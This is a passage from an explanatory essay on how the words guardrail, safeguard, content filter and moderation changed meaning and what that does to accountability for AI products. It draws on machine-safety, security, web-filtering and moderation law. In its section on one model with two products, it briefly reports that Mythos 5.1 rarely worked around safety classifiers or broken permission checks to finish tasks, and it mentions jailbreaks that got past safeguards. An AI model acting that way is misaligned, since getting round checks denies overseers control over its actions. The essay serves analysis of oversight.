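# How the words for AI safety measures changed meaning, and what that did to accountability

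## What the four words can refer to in an AI system

Guardrail, safeguard, content filter and moderation are common words for measures that stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system from causing harm. All four are older than the systems they now describe. Safeguard came from machine guards and data security, content filter and moderation from web blocking and forum rules, and guardrail from a metaphor in policy writing. An engineer, a lawyer, a buyer and a journalist may each use one of these words for a different part of the same chatbot. That can affect accountability, which is the ability to say who owed a duty, whether they met it, and who must answer if they did not.

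The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, the program that turns an input into an output, from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as content filters and a chat window. The developer trains the model, the integrator builds a product on it, and the deployer uses the product with patients, shoppers or staff. One company can hold all three roles. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the roles are split, a failure at one organisation can travel down the supply chain to the others.

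Even the names of the roles vary. Bengio and colleagues count anyone who builds or adapts a model or system as an AI developer, so their term includes integrators. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI models in use, combines integrator and deployer into one role.

### The layers of a deployed chatbot

These organisations can constrain a chatbot at seven places, or layers. In the table, "customer" means an organisation that buys access to the model or to a product built on it.

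| Layer | Who controls it | What a customer can inspect or change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Usually nothing |
| Trained refusals | Developer | Can test them; can change them only by training the model further |
| System prompt | Integrator, sometimes deployer | Everything, if the customer writes it; often nothing, if it buys a finished product |
| Runtime classifiers | Developer, cloud host or integrator | Often the thresholds, rarely the classifier itself |
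| Account enforcement | Developer or cloud host | Sees warnings and suspensions; can sometimes negotiate what the provider logs |
| Usage policy | Developer or cloud host | Can read it; some customers negotiate exceptions |
| Organisational and legal controls | Deployer, provider, lawmakers | Its own procedures in full |

A developer can constrain a model before training starts by removing material, such as papers on dangerous viruses, from the training text, so that the model never acquires the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) presents this filtering as a way to build safeguards into open-weight models, whose learned parameters (the "weights") anyone may download. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and errors and cost limit its use on large datasets.

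Developers then train the model on examples of suitable refusals and reward the answers that human raters prefer. This produces a tendency stored in the weights, with no separate part that anyone could read or remove. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, call the guarantees of such training statistical, because the examples cover only a small sample of what users may type. Ansari finds that further training by someone else can also remove the protections inside a model, although controls that a platform runs outside the model can survive.

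The system prompt is the written instructions that the model receives before the user's words, for instance "answer only questions about appointments". It is easy to write and change, but it is weak because, as Ramnauth and colleagues stress, instructing a model to behave in a certain way does not guarantee that it will.

Runtime classifiers are separate programs or models that check incoming messages and outgoing answers and can block or flag them. Control over them is often split between vendor and customer. In Foundry, its cloud service for building on AI models, Microsoft lets customers choose how severe hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content must be before the classifiers act, but they need approval to switch that detection off. Ansari, who read vendors' documentation in May 2026, describes other arrangements. Google gives customers four harm categories with five thresholds. Anthropic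 runs classifiers on its own servers and does not publish a full list of what triggers a refusal. OpenAI offers a free moderation classifier that runs only when the customer's software calls it.

A customer who can set the controls may still misread them. Microsoft's guardrails page describes the threshold that flags everything from low severity upwards as "least restrictive", but an older Microsoft page, *Configure content filters*, describes a setting with the same effect as the strictest.

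Account enforcement acts on customers and users more than on single messages. The provider keeps records, looks for patterns of abuse and suspends offenders. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps prompts for 90 days to investigate activity a classifier flagged as suspicious.

A usage policy is contract text about what a customer may do with a model. It doesn't block anything by itself, but it gives the provider grounds for ending someone's access. It can also shift a duty to another party. Microsoft, for example, makes customers responsible for ensuring their applications comply with its code of conduct. Anthropic's policy covers more than ten categories of harm and, Ansari notes, allows exceptions for certain government customers.

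The outermost layer consists of people, procedures and law, such as a nurse who approves each reply or a statute that requires a risk assessment. Human reviewers are known to be prone to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much. Access rules also belong to this layer, and they can be the main difference between two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. If the underlying model is the same, the safeguards that separate the two products are presumably outside the weights, unlike those in *Deep Ignorance*, which are inside them.

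### Drift, divergence and substitution

Words and layers can come apart in several ways, and each way calls for different evidence.

Drift is a change over time in what a word means within one community. Among people who run online services, "moderation" once meant mainly that a person read posts and removed some of them. OpenAI's moderation service is a classifier that sorts text and images into categories of harm without a person reviewing them.

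Divergence means that two communities use one word for different things at the same time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "guardrails" only for classifiers that block requests and responses while a model is in use, and lists data filtering and refusal training as separate techniques. Ramnauth and colleagues (2026) use "guardrail" for all of these measures, from training through prompts to output filters.

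Substitution means replacing one word with another while the thing it refers to stays the same. Customers who wanted to switch off Microsoft's classifiers used to apply through a form titled "Modified Content Filters". The newer documentation links to "Modified Guardrails" instead, though the linked form for government customers still has "Content Filtering" in its title. Microsoft has also added new functions under the new name, including checks on the tools that an AI agent uses, so the change is purely a substitution only for the classifiers that both the older and newer documentation describe.

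Showing that a word's meaning has drifted requires texts from one community at two dates. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) places guardrails under deployment, apart from training, while the 2026 paper by Ramnauth and colleagues uses the word more broadly. This difference doesn't establish that the meaning broadened in two years, because the papers come from different research groups and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* still used the narrow sense in 2026.

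Sources also differ on which word is the general term. Bengio and colleagues treat a content filter as one kind of safeguard. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, instead uses content safety filter as the general term, which covers "safeguard LLMs" (large language models) and two sorts of guardrail.

Buyers run into this too. Jonathan (2026), a customer writing on Microsoft's question forum, complained that the company documented its Content Safety service and its Guardrails as separate topics, with no clear diagram of how they relate. A moderator labeled "Microsoft External Staff" replied, "I understand the confusion here". The guardrails run on classifiers from Content Safety, which Microsoft previously called Content Moderator.

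### A dangerous dose

Suppose, to take a realistic example, that a clinic offers its patients a chatbot, which a software firm built on a model that a large AI company trained. A parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a small child, and the chatbot answers with a dangerous dose. The clinic writes in its incident report that "the guardrail failed".

If "guardrail" means the model's trained refusals, attention turns to the AI developer, which perhaps should have trained the model to decline the question or refer it to a professional. The developer can answer that it never promised this, and that a model that refused every question about doses would be useless to nurses.

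The word could also mean the system prompt. In that case, the software firm, as integrator, had written "never state a dose", and the model stated one anyway. The firm then has to explain why it relied on an instruction that cannot guarantee compliance and added nothing to catch violations. If the clinic's own staff had deleted that line, the clinic would have to explain the failure instead.

If "the guardrail" means a runtime classifier, there may have been no guardrail against a wrong dose. The risks that Microsoft lists for its classifiers include hate, violence, self-harm, attacks on the prompt, copyrighted text and personal information, but not wrong doses. If the firm used them, a polite and fluent answer with a bad number in it would probably pass, and the classifiers would have worked as designed. The nearest control is groundedness detection, which compares an answer with source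 documents that the customer supplies. It is off by default in the older documentation. In the newer documentation it is a preview feature that works for models but not yet for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. So the meaning of "the guardrail failed" depends here on whether the firm switched the feature on, whether it supplied a correct dosing table, and whether it built the chatbot as an agent.

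The measure could also be a usage policy. If the developer's terms required a professional to review medical answers, whoever accepted those terms broke a contract, and no component malfunctioned. If the clinic had promised that a nurse would approve each reply, then dropped the step to save time, the failure is the clinic's. The two remaining layers hardly fit the case, because the parent abused nothing and a developer has little reason to filter ordinary dosing information out of its training data.

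Calling the nurse's approval a safeguard would not help, because definitions of the word differ. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions by frontier AI developers to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. The nurse's approval does not fit that definition, because it is not technical and the clinic is not a frontier developer. It does fit the definition in the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, which covers any protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm.

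Better records would settle part of this. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a test of a filter, Jev, placed around a language model. Without the filter, the model answered 527 of 720 prompts from sets labelled harmful. With Jev screening the input, that fell to 17, though Jev also blocked 24 prompts from a set labelled safe. In another set-up, Jev also checked some of the answers, and the experimenters kept separate counts of the inputs Jev blocked, the prompts the model refused, the answers Jev blocked and the answers that reached the user. A clinic that kept such a log could see that the dose had passed every check. The log would not show which check should have caught the dose, because that depends on duties set by contracts, promises and law. The law may not settle the question either. Ansari cites an argument by Kontosis that the European Union's AI Act places duties on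 model developers but leaves accountability for harm at the deployment stage largely unresolved.

### When a word's meaning matters

Plenty of confusion about these words is harmless. Two engineers may mean different things by "guardrail", notice after five minutes and carry on. It takes more than that to show that the meaning of a word affected accountability, and three questions help to sort the cases:

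1. Does the record contain two readings of the word?
2. Would those readings assign different duties?
3. Did the outcome turn on which reading prevailed?

The record here means contracts, drafts, court papers, correspondence and incident reports. It must show that someone involved held a second reading of a word like "guardrail", or acted on it, because an outsider can nearly always imagine one. In the clinic's case, a purchase contract that promised "guardrails against unsafe advice" would be good evidence if the software firm, in its own emails, used the word only for Microsoft's classifiers.

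Even when a word has two real meanings, the choice between them may not change who has which duties. If a single company had trained the model, built the product and run the clinic's service, its engineers would need to know whether the word meant "trained refusal" or "runtime classifier" to know what to repair, but the company would have to answer to the parent either way.

The third question is the hardest because it asks about something that did not happen. Courts, agencies and companies record reasons for their decisions, but they seldom record what they would have decided had a word meant something else. Many disputes end in a settlement or a quiet software fix, with no reasons given. Outcomes also tend to have more than one cause. A court might hold the clinic liable simply because it had dropped the nurse's review, in which case the meaning of "guardrail" would have made no difference,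 even if the parties had badly misunderstood each other. It is also possible that the software firm knew exactly what the clinic wanted and declined to build it at the price, which would make the dispute about money.

Some evidence can show that the word did matter. A judge may rest a ruling on a definition, negotiators may rewrite a clause after discovering that they had read it differently, or an investigator may move the blame from one organisation to another once the failed component has been named. Without such evidence, a clear yes to both earlier questions shows only that the word could have mattered.

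## Safeguard: from machine guards and data security to AI models

Several professions have their own written definition of "safeguard", and the definitions differ even on what a safeguard protects.

| Field | What a safeguard protects | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery safety | The health of people near a machine | Moving parts, heat, noise and other hazards of the machine |
| US federal information security | Information systems and the data in them | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability |
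| US health and consumer-finance law | Patients' electronic records, customers' financial data | Intruders, careless staff, disasters |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | The commitment to use nuclear material peacefully | A state that diverts the material to weapons |

### Machine guards

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010), the International Organization for Standardization's basic standard for machine designers, defines a safeguard as a "guard or protective device". A guard is a physical barrier that forms part of the machine, such as a cover or a door. Protective devices are all other safeguards, such as a light beam that detects an arm crossing it, or a control that runs a press only while the operator holds it down with both hands. The standard has a wider term, protective measure, for everything that reduces risk. Training, supervision, warning signs and protective clothing are protective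 measures but not safeguards.

Safeguards are a designer's second choice. The first is inherently safe design, which means removing a hazard or reducing its risk by changing the machine itself, "without the use of guards or protective devices". A designer who can lower the force of a closing lid should do that before fitting a cover. Safeguards are for the hazards that remain, and warnings and instructions come last. This order reflects experience that changes to the machine usually last, while guards break and workers take them off to save time.

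ISO/IEC Guide 51, the 2014 guidance for writers of all kinds of safety standards, follows the same order. It uses "risk reduction measure" as its general term and doesn't define "safeguard". It also advises against using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they add no information, since readers may take them as a promise that no risk is left. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

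A manufacturer shows compliance mainly through a file that records the hazards it found, its estimate of each risk, the measures it chose and the risk that remains. The draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), still links safeguarding to guards and protective devices, and it specifies records thorough enough for others to trace what the manufacturer did.

### Security controls and personal data

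In information security, "safeguard" covers almost any precaution. FIPS 200, a 2006 US federal standard, defines safeguards as "protective measures prescribed to meet the security requirements" of an information system. These can include software features, management rules, staff vetting and building locks. FIPS 200 gives "security controls" and "countermeasures" as synonyms. The glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, which covers US military and intelligence systems, has a nearly identical entry.

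These definitions are circular, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in turn defines a security control as a safeguard or countermeasure. This causes little trouble in practice, since NIST also publishes a catalogue of numbered controls, and an agency selects the ones its system needs. Assessors read the agency's documents, interview its staff and test the mechanisms. A senior official must then accept the remaining risk in writing before the system may operate. US government contracts that require "basic safeguarding" use the word in this sense.

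Two US rules on personal data divide safeguards into administrative, technical and physical types. The Security Rule of 2003, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to hospitals, insurers and the firms that handle electronic health data for them. It defines technical safeguards as "the technology and the policy and procedures for its use" that protect the data and control access to it, so even this type includes written rules. Administrative safeguards include a risk analysis, staff training and a named security official, and physical safeguards include rules for discarding old disks.

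The clinic must write down its policies and keep them for six years, and federal investigators can demand them after a breach. In the 2003 text, some specifications are only "addressable", which means a clinic may leave one out if it documents why the measure would be unreasonable and adopts an equivalent where it can. Leaving one out without documenting the reason is a violation.

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Safeguards Rule covers mortgage brokers, tax preparers, car dealers that arrange credit and other financial firms outside banking. Each must run a written programme of administrative, technical and physical safeguards that suits its size and the sensitivity of its data. In 2021 the Commission added specific requirements, including encryption, multi-factor authentication and a qualified person in charge who reports to the board in writing at least once a year. A firm that doesn't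 monitor its systems continuously must commission a penetration test every year and scan for vulnerabilities every six months. All covered firms must also require their service providers by contract to maintain safeguards, which extends the duty to software vendors that the rule does not regulate directly.

### Nuclear inspection

A nuclear safeguard is a form of monitoring, not a barrier. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's 1972 model for these agreements gives their objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity of plutonium is eight kilograms.

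The state declares what material it has. Inspectors count and weigh it, take samples, and leave seals and cameras so they will notice if anyone moves it. Inspectors can tell from a broken seal that someone may have opened a container, but the seal can't stop a government from opening it.

Under nuclear safeguards, an outside body, the IAEA, judges whether a state has complied. It reports every year on whether it saw signs that nuclear material had been diverted, and the state cannot certify itself because it is the party under suspicion. The IAEA treats protecting the material from thieves as a separate subject, which it calls nuclear security. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses "safeguards" more broadly, to include the physical protection of American plants, and notes the difference in its glossary.

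### From Llama Guard to misuse safeguards

In December 2023 Hakan Inan and colleagues at Meta published Llama Guard, which they described in their title as an "LLM-based input-output safeguard". They had further trained a language model with seven billion parameters to read a user's prompt or a chatbot's answer and label it safe or unsafe. The model also sorted unsafe text into one of six categories of harm, which included violence and hate, illegal weapons, and suicide and self-harm. Developers could supply their own categories in the instructions.

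Llama Guard resembles the light beam on a press. Each is a separate part that detects a dangerous event and sends a signal, and the surrounding system has to act on that signal. The resemblance may be accidental, but a chatbot's own tendency to refuse is not part of a safeguard in this sense.

Ramnauth and colleagues keep to this usage in 2026. Under "external safeguards" they discuss moderation models that wrap around another model, such as Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service, and they treat refusal training separately, as alignment. They criticize these classifiers for depending on a fixed list of harms and limited labelled examples. The classifiers can therefore miss subtle harm, implicit bias and harmful text in less familiar languages, and a stricter threshold leads to more refusals of harmless requests.

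The UK AI Security Institute used "safeguard" more broadly in its 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. Its definition covers technical interventions inside or outside the model's weights. It includes refusal training, classifiers, access controls, and procedures for finding and fixing weaknesses after release.

The institute also set out how a developer could show that its safeguards are good enough. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against which kinds of attacker, describes them, and gathers evidence of how well they work, for example by having testers try to get past them. It then plans how to reassess them after release and argues that the evidence and the plan are enough. This is more like a machine builder's file than a nuclear inspection, because the developer sets the requirement and writes the justification.

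Bengio and colleagues use the term even more broadly, for "any protective measure". The technical safeguards they discuss range from the selection of training data to monitoring after release, so the term also covers trained refusals.

Machine designers would classify some of these measures differently. The filtering of training data, which O'Brien and colleagues call a safeguard, would be inherently safe design in ISO's scheme because it removes the hazard from the model. Trained refusals are harder to place. They change how the model operates without adding a separate device, so they also fit ISO's wording for inherently safe design. But ISO ranks that category first because changes to the machine itself tend to last, whereas a clever prompt or further training can undo a refusal.

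### One model, two products

Whether refusals count as safeguards has become a practical question for customers choosing between Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the technical documentation, that the only difference is that Mythos has "more permissive safeguards", chiefly in the life sciences and cybersecurity. Both models have the same list price, and organisations that want Mythos apply through a verification programme for one of those two fields.

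Anthropic had described the mechanism in September, in the documentation for the previous pair. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 confirms that the two have identical weights. For cybersecurity, the mechanism works in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which examines the conversation. The results from both stages determine whether the conversation is blocked. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the requests that the classifiers flag. The classifiers fired so consistently in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and the company published scores only for Mythos.

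So Fable's additional safeguards are runtime classifiers. It is less clear what else the word covers, because the card uses it in several ways. In the summary, Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards". In a passage on test methods, the same model "has no safeguards", and the cybersecurity chapter reports its results "with safeguards off". These statements may be consistent if approved customers get Mythos with some classifiers still running and Anthropic's testers switched them all off.

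No reading of "safeguards" accounts consistently for trained refusals. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests in coding and computer-use tests about as often as other recent Claude models did. If it has no safeguards, then refusals aren't safeguards. However, the card also mentions a "helpful-only" version, which "does not include any safeguards" either. Anthropic tests this version separately from Mythos, and the difference between them seems to be the training that makes Mythos decline harmful requests, so here the term does include refusals.

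The card uses "safeguard" in two senses, and a researcher who reads all two hundred pages can probably tell which applies where. A buyer who sees only the statement that Mythos has no safeguards might expect a model that refuses nothing, while one who sees only the summary might expect a milder version of Fable's classifiers. Nothing in the card shows that anyone acted on the wrong reading.

Vendors can also change safeguards outside the weights without touching the model, which matters to buyers. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release of a Mythos-class model. It released one, Fable 5, on June 9, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out was less than three months later. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a changelog entry from two days after the release notes that a previous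 version of the card had described the "initial version" of one set of safeguards, which suggests that they had already changed.

A new classifier, introduced on July 1, was made to block the jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's restrictions) that had led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that it stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases. The headline substitutes "guardrails" for "classifier", the word used in the summary beneath it.

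In August, by contrast, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It kept blocking virology, toxicology and other work that could serve both medicine and weapons. A customer who signed up in June had used at least three sets of safeguards by the middle of August, all under one product name. A contract that promised "Fable 5 with its safeguards" would have needed a date to show which set it meant.

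### What "the model has safeguards" suggests to different readers

A lawyer who advises hospitals or lenders is used to safeguards that come with a duty. Someone has assessed the risks, a named person is in charge, and a regulator can ask to see the policies on file. When a vendor writes that its model has safeguards, the lawyer may assume that the vendor has a comparable programme. It may well have one, but the statement would also be true if it had only a single classifier that it could loosen next month. The system card is the closest equivalent to the policies on file, and whether a customer can hold the vendor to it depends on the contract.

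For a security officer, safeguards are controls that keep the organisation's data confidential, intact and available. Fable's safeguards are meant to stop the customer's own users from doing harm with the model, and they can work against the officer's aim. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, an analysis for corporate buyers, lists mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic among the two models' conditions. It warns that there is now little separation between safety monitoring and possible government access to the data. If a hospital sends patient records to such a model, the retention that serves as an AI safeguard also creates a new place where the records need safeguarding in the HIPAA sense.

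Safety engineers who heard that a model had safeguards would assume it was still hazardous, since safeguards are for hazards that design could not remove. That is true of Fable, which has the same weights as Mythos. They might also assume that the safeguards protect the operator, as a machine guard does, but Fable's classifiers protect other people from the operator. ISO expects designers to plan for misuse only if it follows from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as reaching into a press to clear a jam, whereas someone who writes a jailbreak is trying to be unpredictable.

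The engineer may also expect too much of the barrier. ISO has a separate term, impeding device, for a low barrier or rail that makes people less likely to enter a danger zone but does not fully prevent it, and doesn't list it among the protective devices. Anthropic considers jailbreaks of its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible", which puts those safeguards somewhere between a closed guard and a rail. Machine designers have long planned for workers who defeat a guard, but a press does not defeat its own guard. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 itself worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task in rare cases, fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored inside the company.

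The engineer would also need to use the word "failed" carefully. ISO 12100 defines a failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, and a note excludes items that consist only of software. A classifier that misses a new kind of attack never had the ability to catch it, so it hasn't lost that ability. An engineer would more naturally call this a design fault or a risk that the designer had accepted.

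Someone from arms control would look for an inspector independent of the developer. Anthropic brings in outside testers, including some who try to break its safeguards, but it chooses them and decides their access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before release to study how far the model could automate AI research. METR noted that its work was not meant to verify claims of compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

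## Content filter and moderation: from web blocking and forum rules to AI models

On the early web, a filter limited what a reader could see, and a moderator decided what forum members could post. The two jobs rarely overlapped. A chatbot's user both writes prompts and reads answers, so a check on the exchange can be called either a filter or moderation, and AI companies have used both terms.

### Web filters in schools and libraries

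Early web filters worked largely from lists. A 2003 expert report from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) describes three methods an internet provider can use. The provider can return a deliberately wrong answer when a computer looks up a listed site, block listed web addresses as they pass through its network, or cut off listed servers. All three block by address, regardless of what is on the page. Some products for homes and schools also searched pages for forbidden words, and blocked some health information as a result.

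The *Childrens’ Internet Protection Act* (1999), a US Senate bill, would have made subsidies for internet access depend on "a technology for filtering or blocking material on the Internet". The Children's Internet Protection Act that Congress passed in December 2000 instead uses the term "technology protection measure", which the U.S. Code defines as "a specific technology that blocks or filters Internet access" to certain material. The new term is little more than a substitute for the old wording, since its definition uses the same two verbs.

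The required filters cover less material than the word "filter" suggests. Schools and libraries that want the subsidy must protect against "visual depictions" that are obscene or are child pornography and, for users under 17, those that are harmful to minors. A filter that did not block any text could meet this requirement. Under the Code, school boards and libraries decide what else is inappropriate for minors, and federal agencies may not set the criteria.

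These provisions place a duty on the school or library that buys the filter, but none on the company that made it. The buyer must certify that it operates the filter, and must repay its discounts if it knowingly breaks that certification. If the filter blocks a page by mistake, staff may disable it for an adult's "bona fide research or other lawful purpose". When the Supreme Court upheld the act in 2003, Justices Kennedy and Breyer, whose votes made the majority, both stressed that an adult could simply ask a librarian to unblock a page.

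That same year, NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, reported to Congress that existing products could meet most of schools' needs. It recommended that vendors train school staff on specific features and that Congress widen the definition to include other technologies that protect children.

### From forum moderators to the Digital Services Act

Moderators were people. On Usenet, a network of discussion groups that began around 1980, some groups had a volunteer moderator who read each message before it went out. Moderators of later web forums more often acted after a message was posted, by deleting posts, closing discussions and banning members.

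In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an online service, as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy enforced content rules through volunteer "board leaders" and used software to screen messages for offensive words. A service that moderated nothing might have been less likely to be held liable. Congress reversed that incentive the next year with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services that restrict objectionable material in good faith.

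As platforms grew, moderation became paid work. "Trust and safety" teams wrote the rules, contractors applied them, and classifiers found most of the posts to review. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers by the end of 2018. The meaning of "moderation" had changed from a person's judgement to a mixture of staff and software well before chatbots became popular.

The European Union wrote this mixture into law in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which governs companies that carry, store or find other people's information. The Act defines content moderation as activities, "whether automated or not", aimed in particular at "detecting, identifying and addressing" illegal content or information that breaks the provider's terms. The measures it lists include demotion, removal, loss of advertising income and account suspension. The Parliament and the Council added the words "whether automated or not",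 which were not in the Commission's 2020 draft.

The definition also requires that the content or information be "provided by recipients of the service", that is, by users. This condition matters more for chatbots. It means that in EU law, moderation applies only to material that came from someone other than the provider.

Procedural duties follow from it. All hosting services, which store information at a user's request, must explain each moderation decision to the affected user in a statement of reasons, as the European Commission summarises the rule. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should preserve, sets out the required contents under Article 17:

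- the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory
- the facts the provider relied on
- whether it used automated means
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it
- the user's options for redress

Online platforms, the hosting services that spread users' information to the public, must also run an internal complaints procedure under Article 20, and software alone may not decide those complaints. Users may also go to an outside dispute body under Article 21. Platforms send their statements of reasons to a public database, but *Record Sufficiency* cites several studies that found large differences in what platforms submit.

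### The words reach AI products

OpenAI used both terms for the same kind of tool. In 2021 it offered customers a "content filter", a model that labelled text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. In August 2022 it replaced this with the "moderation endpoint", which scores text that a customer's software sends.

Todor Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described the underlying classifier that month in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. The classifier's categories were sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Harmful messages are rare in ordinary traffic, so a random sample would have wasted much of the labellers' time. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the examples that people label next and is then retrained on them.

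The endpoint does less than the European definition of moderation covers. It detects and identifies content but leaves the "addressing" to the customer's software, which can block the message, warn the user or ignore the score. OpenAI also uses the technology for moderation in the older sense. According to its transparency report for 2024, a specially trained version checks shared ChatGPT conversations and "GPTs", customised chatbots that users build and can publish in a store. The report also mentions a new model, introduced in September 2024, that scored 42% better on an internal test of text and images, with much of the gain in languages other than English.

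Microsoft changed its names in a different order. Its Content Moderator service screened users' posts and at one time included a tool for human reviewers. Microsoft released a successor, Azure AI Content Safety, in October 2023 and deprecated Content Moderator in February 2024. It later renamed its content filters guardrails.

Google's documentation for its Gemini models uses the terms "safety settings", "safety filters" and "content filters". Customers can adjust the thresholds, but they cannot switch off the protection against child sexual abuse material. Google's cloud documentation describes the content filters as a barrier to harmful output that doesn't influence the model's behaviour, so the term excludes refusals the model learned in training.

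Google used the word "moderation" rather than "filter" for the models that others can download. *ShieldGemma: Generative AI Content Moderation Based on Gemma* (Wenjun Zeng and colleagues, July 2024) describes a set of classifiers in three sizes, built on Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. They judge whether a user's prompt or a model's answer contains sexually explicit material, dangerous content, harassment or hate speech. The Gemini filters do roughly the same job, as does Meta's Llama Guard, which is called a "safeguard" in the title of its paper. Google's toolkit for developers lists ShieldGemma under input and output safeguards.

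### Filters that act before training

In AI, "filter" can also mean removing text from training data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about dangerous biology, but developers more often filter out obscene, hateful or low-quality text. Someone who reads that a company "filters harmful content" can't tell whether the company kept the material out of the training data or trained the model on it and uses a classifier to block the answers.

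One widely used method of filtering training data removes pages that contain listed words, much like the web filters a school librarian would have known in 2000. Google researchers used it to clean C4, a large collection of web text for training. Their list came from the photo agency Shutterstock, which had compiled it to keep rude words out of its search suggestions. They dropped every page that contained a listed word, whatever the context.

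Other filters have learned from forum moderation. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) describes one, HateBERT, which was trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. Another, a classifier for the Dolma training set, was trained on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. A moderator's decision about a forum can therefore affect which pages a language model learns from years later.

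That paper, from June 2026, mainly audited such filters together with the classifiers that check a finished system. The team searched 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for mentions of gender and regional origin. It then compared how four training-data filters and three guardrail models judged 308,308 sentences. The filters were HateBERT, the Dolma classifier, the Shutterstock list and a list of slurs from Hatebase. The guardrail models were Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

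The audit measures agreement with Cohen's kappa. If two systems agree on a share *p* of the sentences and would agree on a share *e* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.604 |
| Shutterstock list and Qwen3Guard | 0.504 |
| Shutterstock list and MD-Judge | 0.498 |
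| Llama Guard and MD-Judge | 0.340 |
| Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard | 0.301 |
| Shutterstock list and Llama Guard | 0.249 |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more with a plain word list than with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail model. Stranisci and colleagues attribute Llama Guard's divergence to its categories, which come from Meta's usage policy and emphasize privacy and intellectual property. A customer who replaced one "guardrail model" with another of the same size could therefore end up blocking quite different content.

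The team also looked for harms that the filters miss. No filter had flagged 257,210 of the sentences, and each guardrail model classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of these as unsafe, roughly 1.5% to 4%. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags in this group were for intellectual property or privacy, which the filters were not designed to catch. Qwen3Guard often flagged non-violent crime and politically sensitive topics. MD-Judge flagged 2,948 sentences for harmful stereotypes or toxic language, which three of the filters target.

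These figures count as "missed harm" only if the guardrail models were right, and the audit gives reason to doubt that. Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guardrail model flagged and 88.5% of those that a filter flagged. The team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages are not general error rates. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time, but they kept so many sentences that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement, so their kappa was only 0.46.

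The students also had to say whether to remove a text from a collection, which is a decision about filtering rather than guardrails. One sentence in the audit is an instruction to disable antivirus software before installing a cracked program. It could be reasonable to leave that sentence in the training data and still stop a chatbot from giving the advice.

The results about people raise a fairness problem for both filters and guardrail models. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences that mention transgender people and 21.5% of those that mention cisgender people, and the other two guardrail models and the Shutterstock list showed similar gaps. Llama Guard also flagged 95.9% of sentences that mention Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. All these rates come from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't apply to ordinary text. The Shutterstock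 list also matched 99.3% of the Central American sentences, which suggests that many came from sexual advertising or similar pages. The audit covers only English.

Even this paper, which separates filters from guardrails in its title, calls guardrails "moderation" in places and cites OpenAI's moderation paper as an example of a guardrail model.

### Trust and safety, and responsible AI

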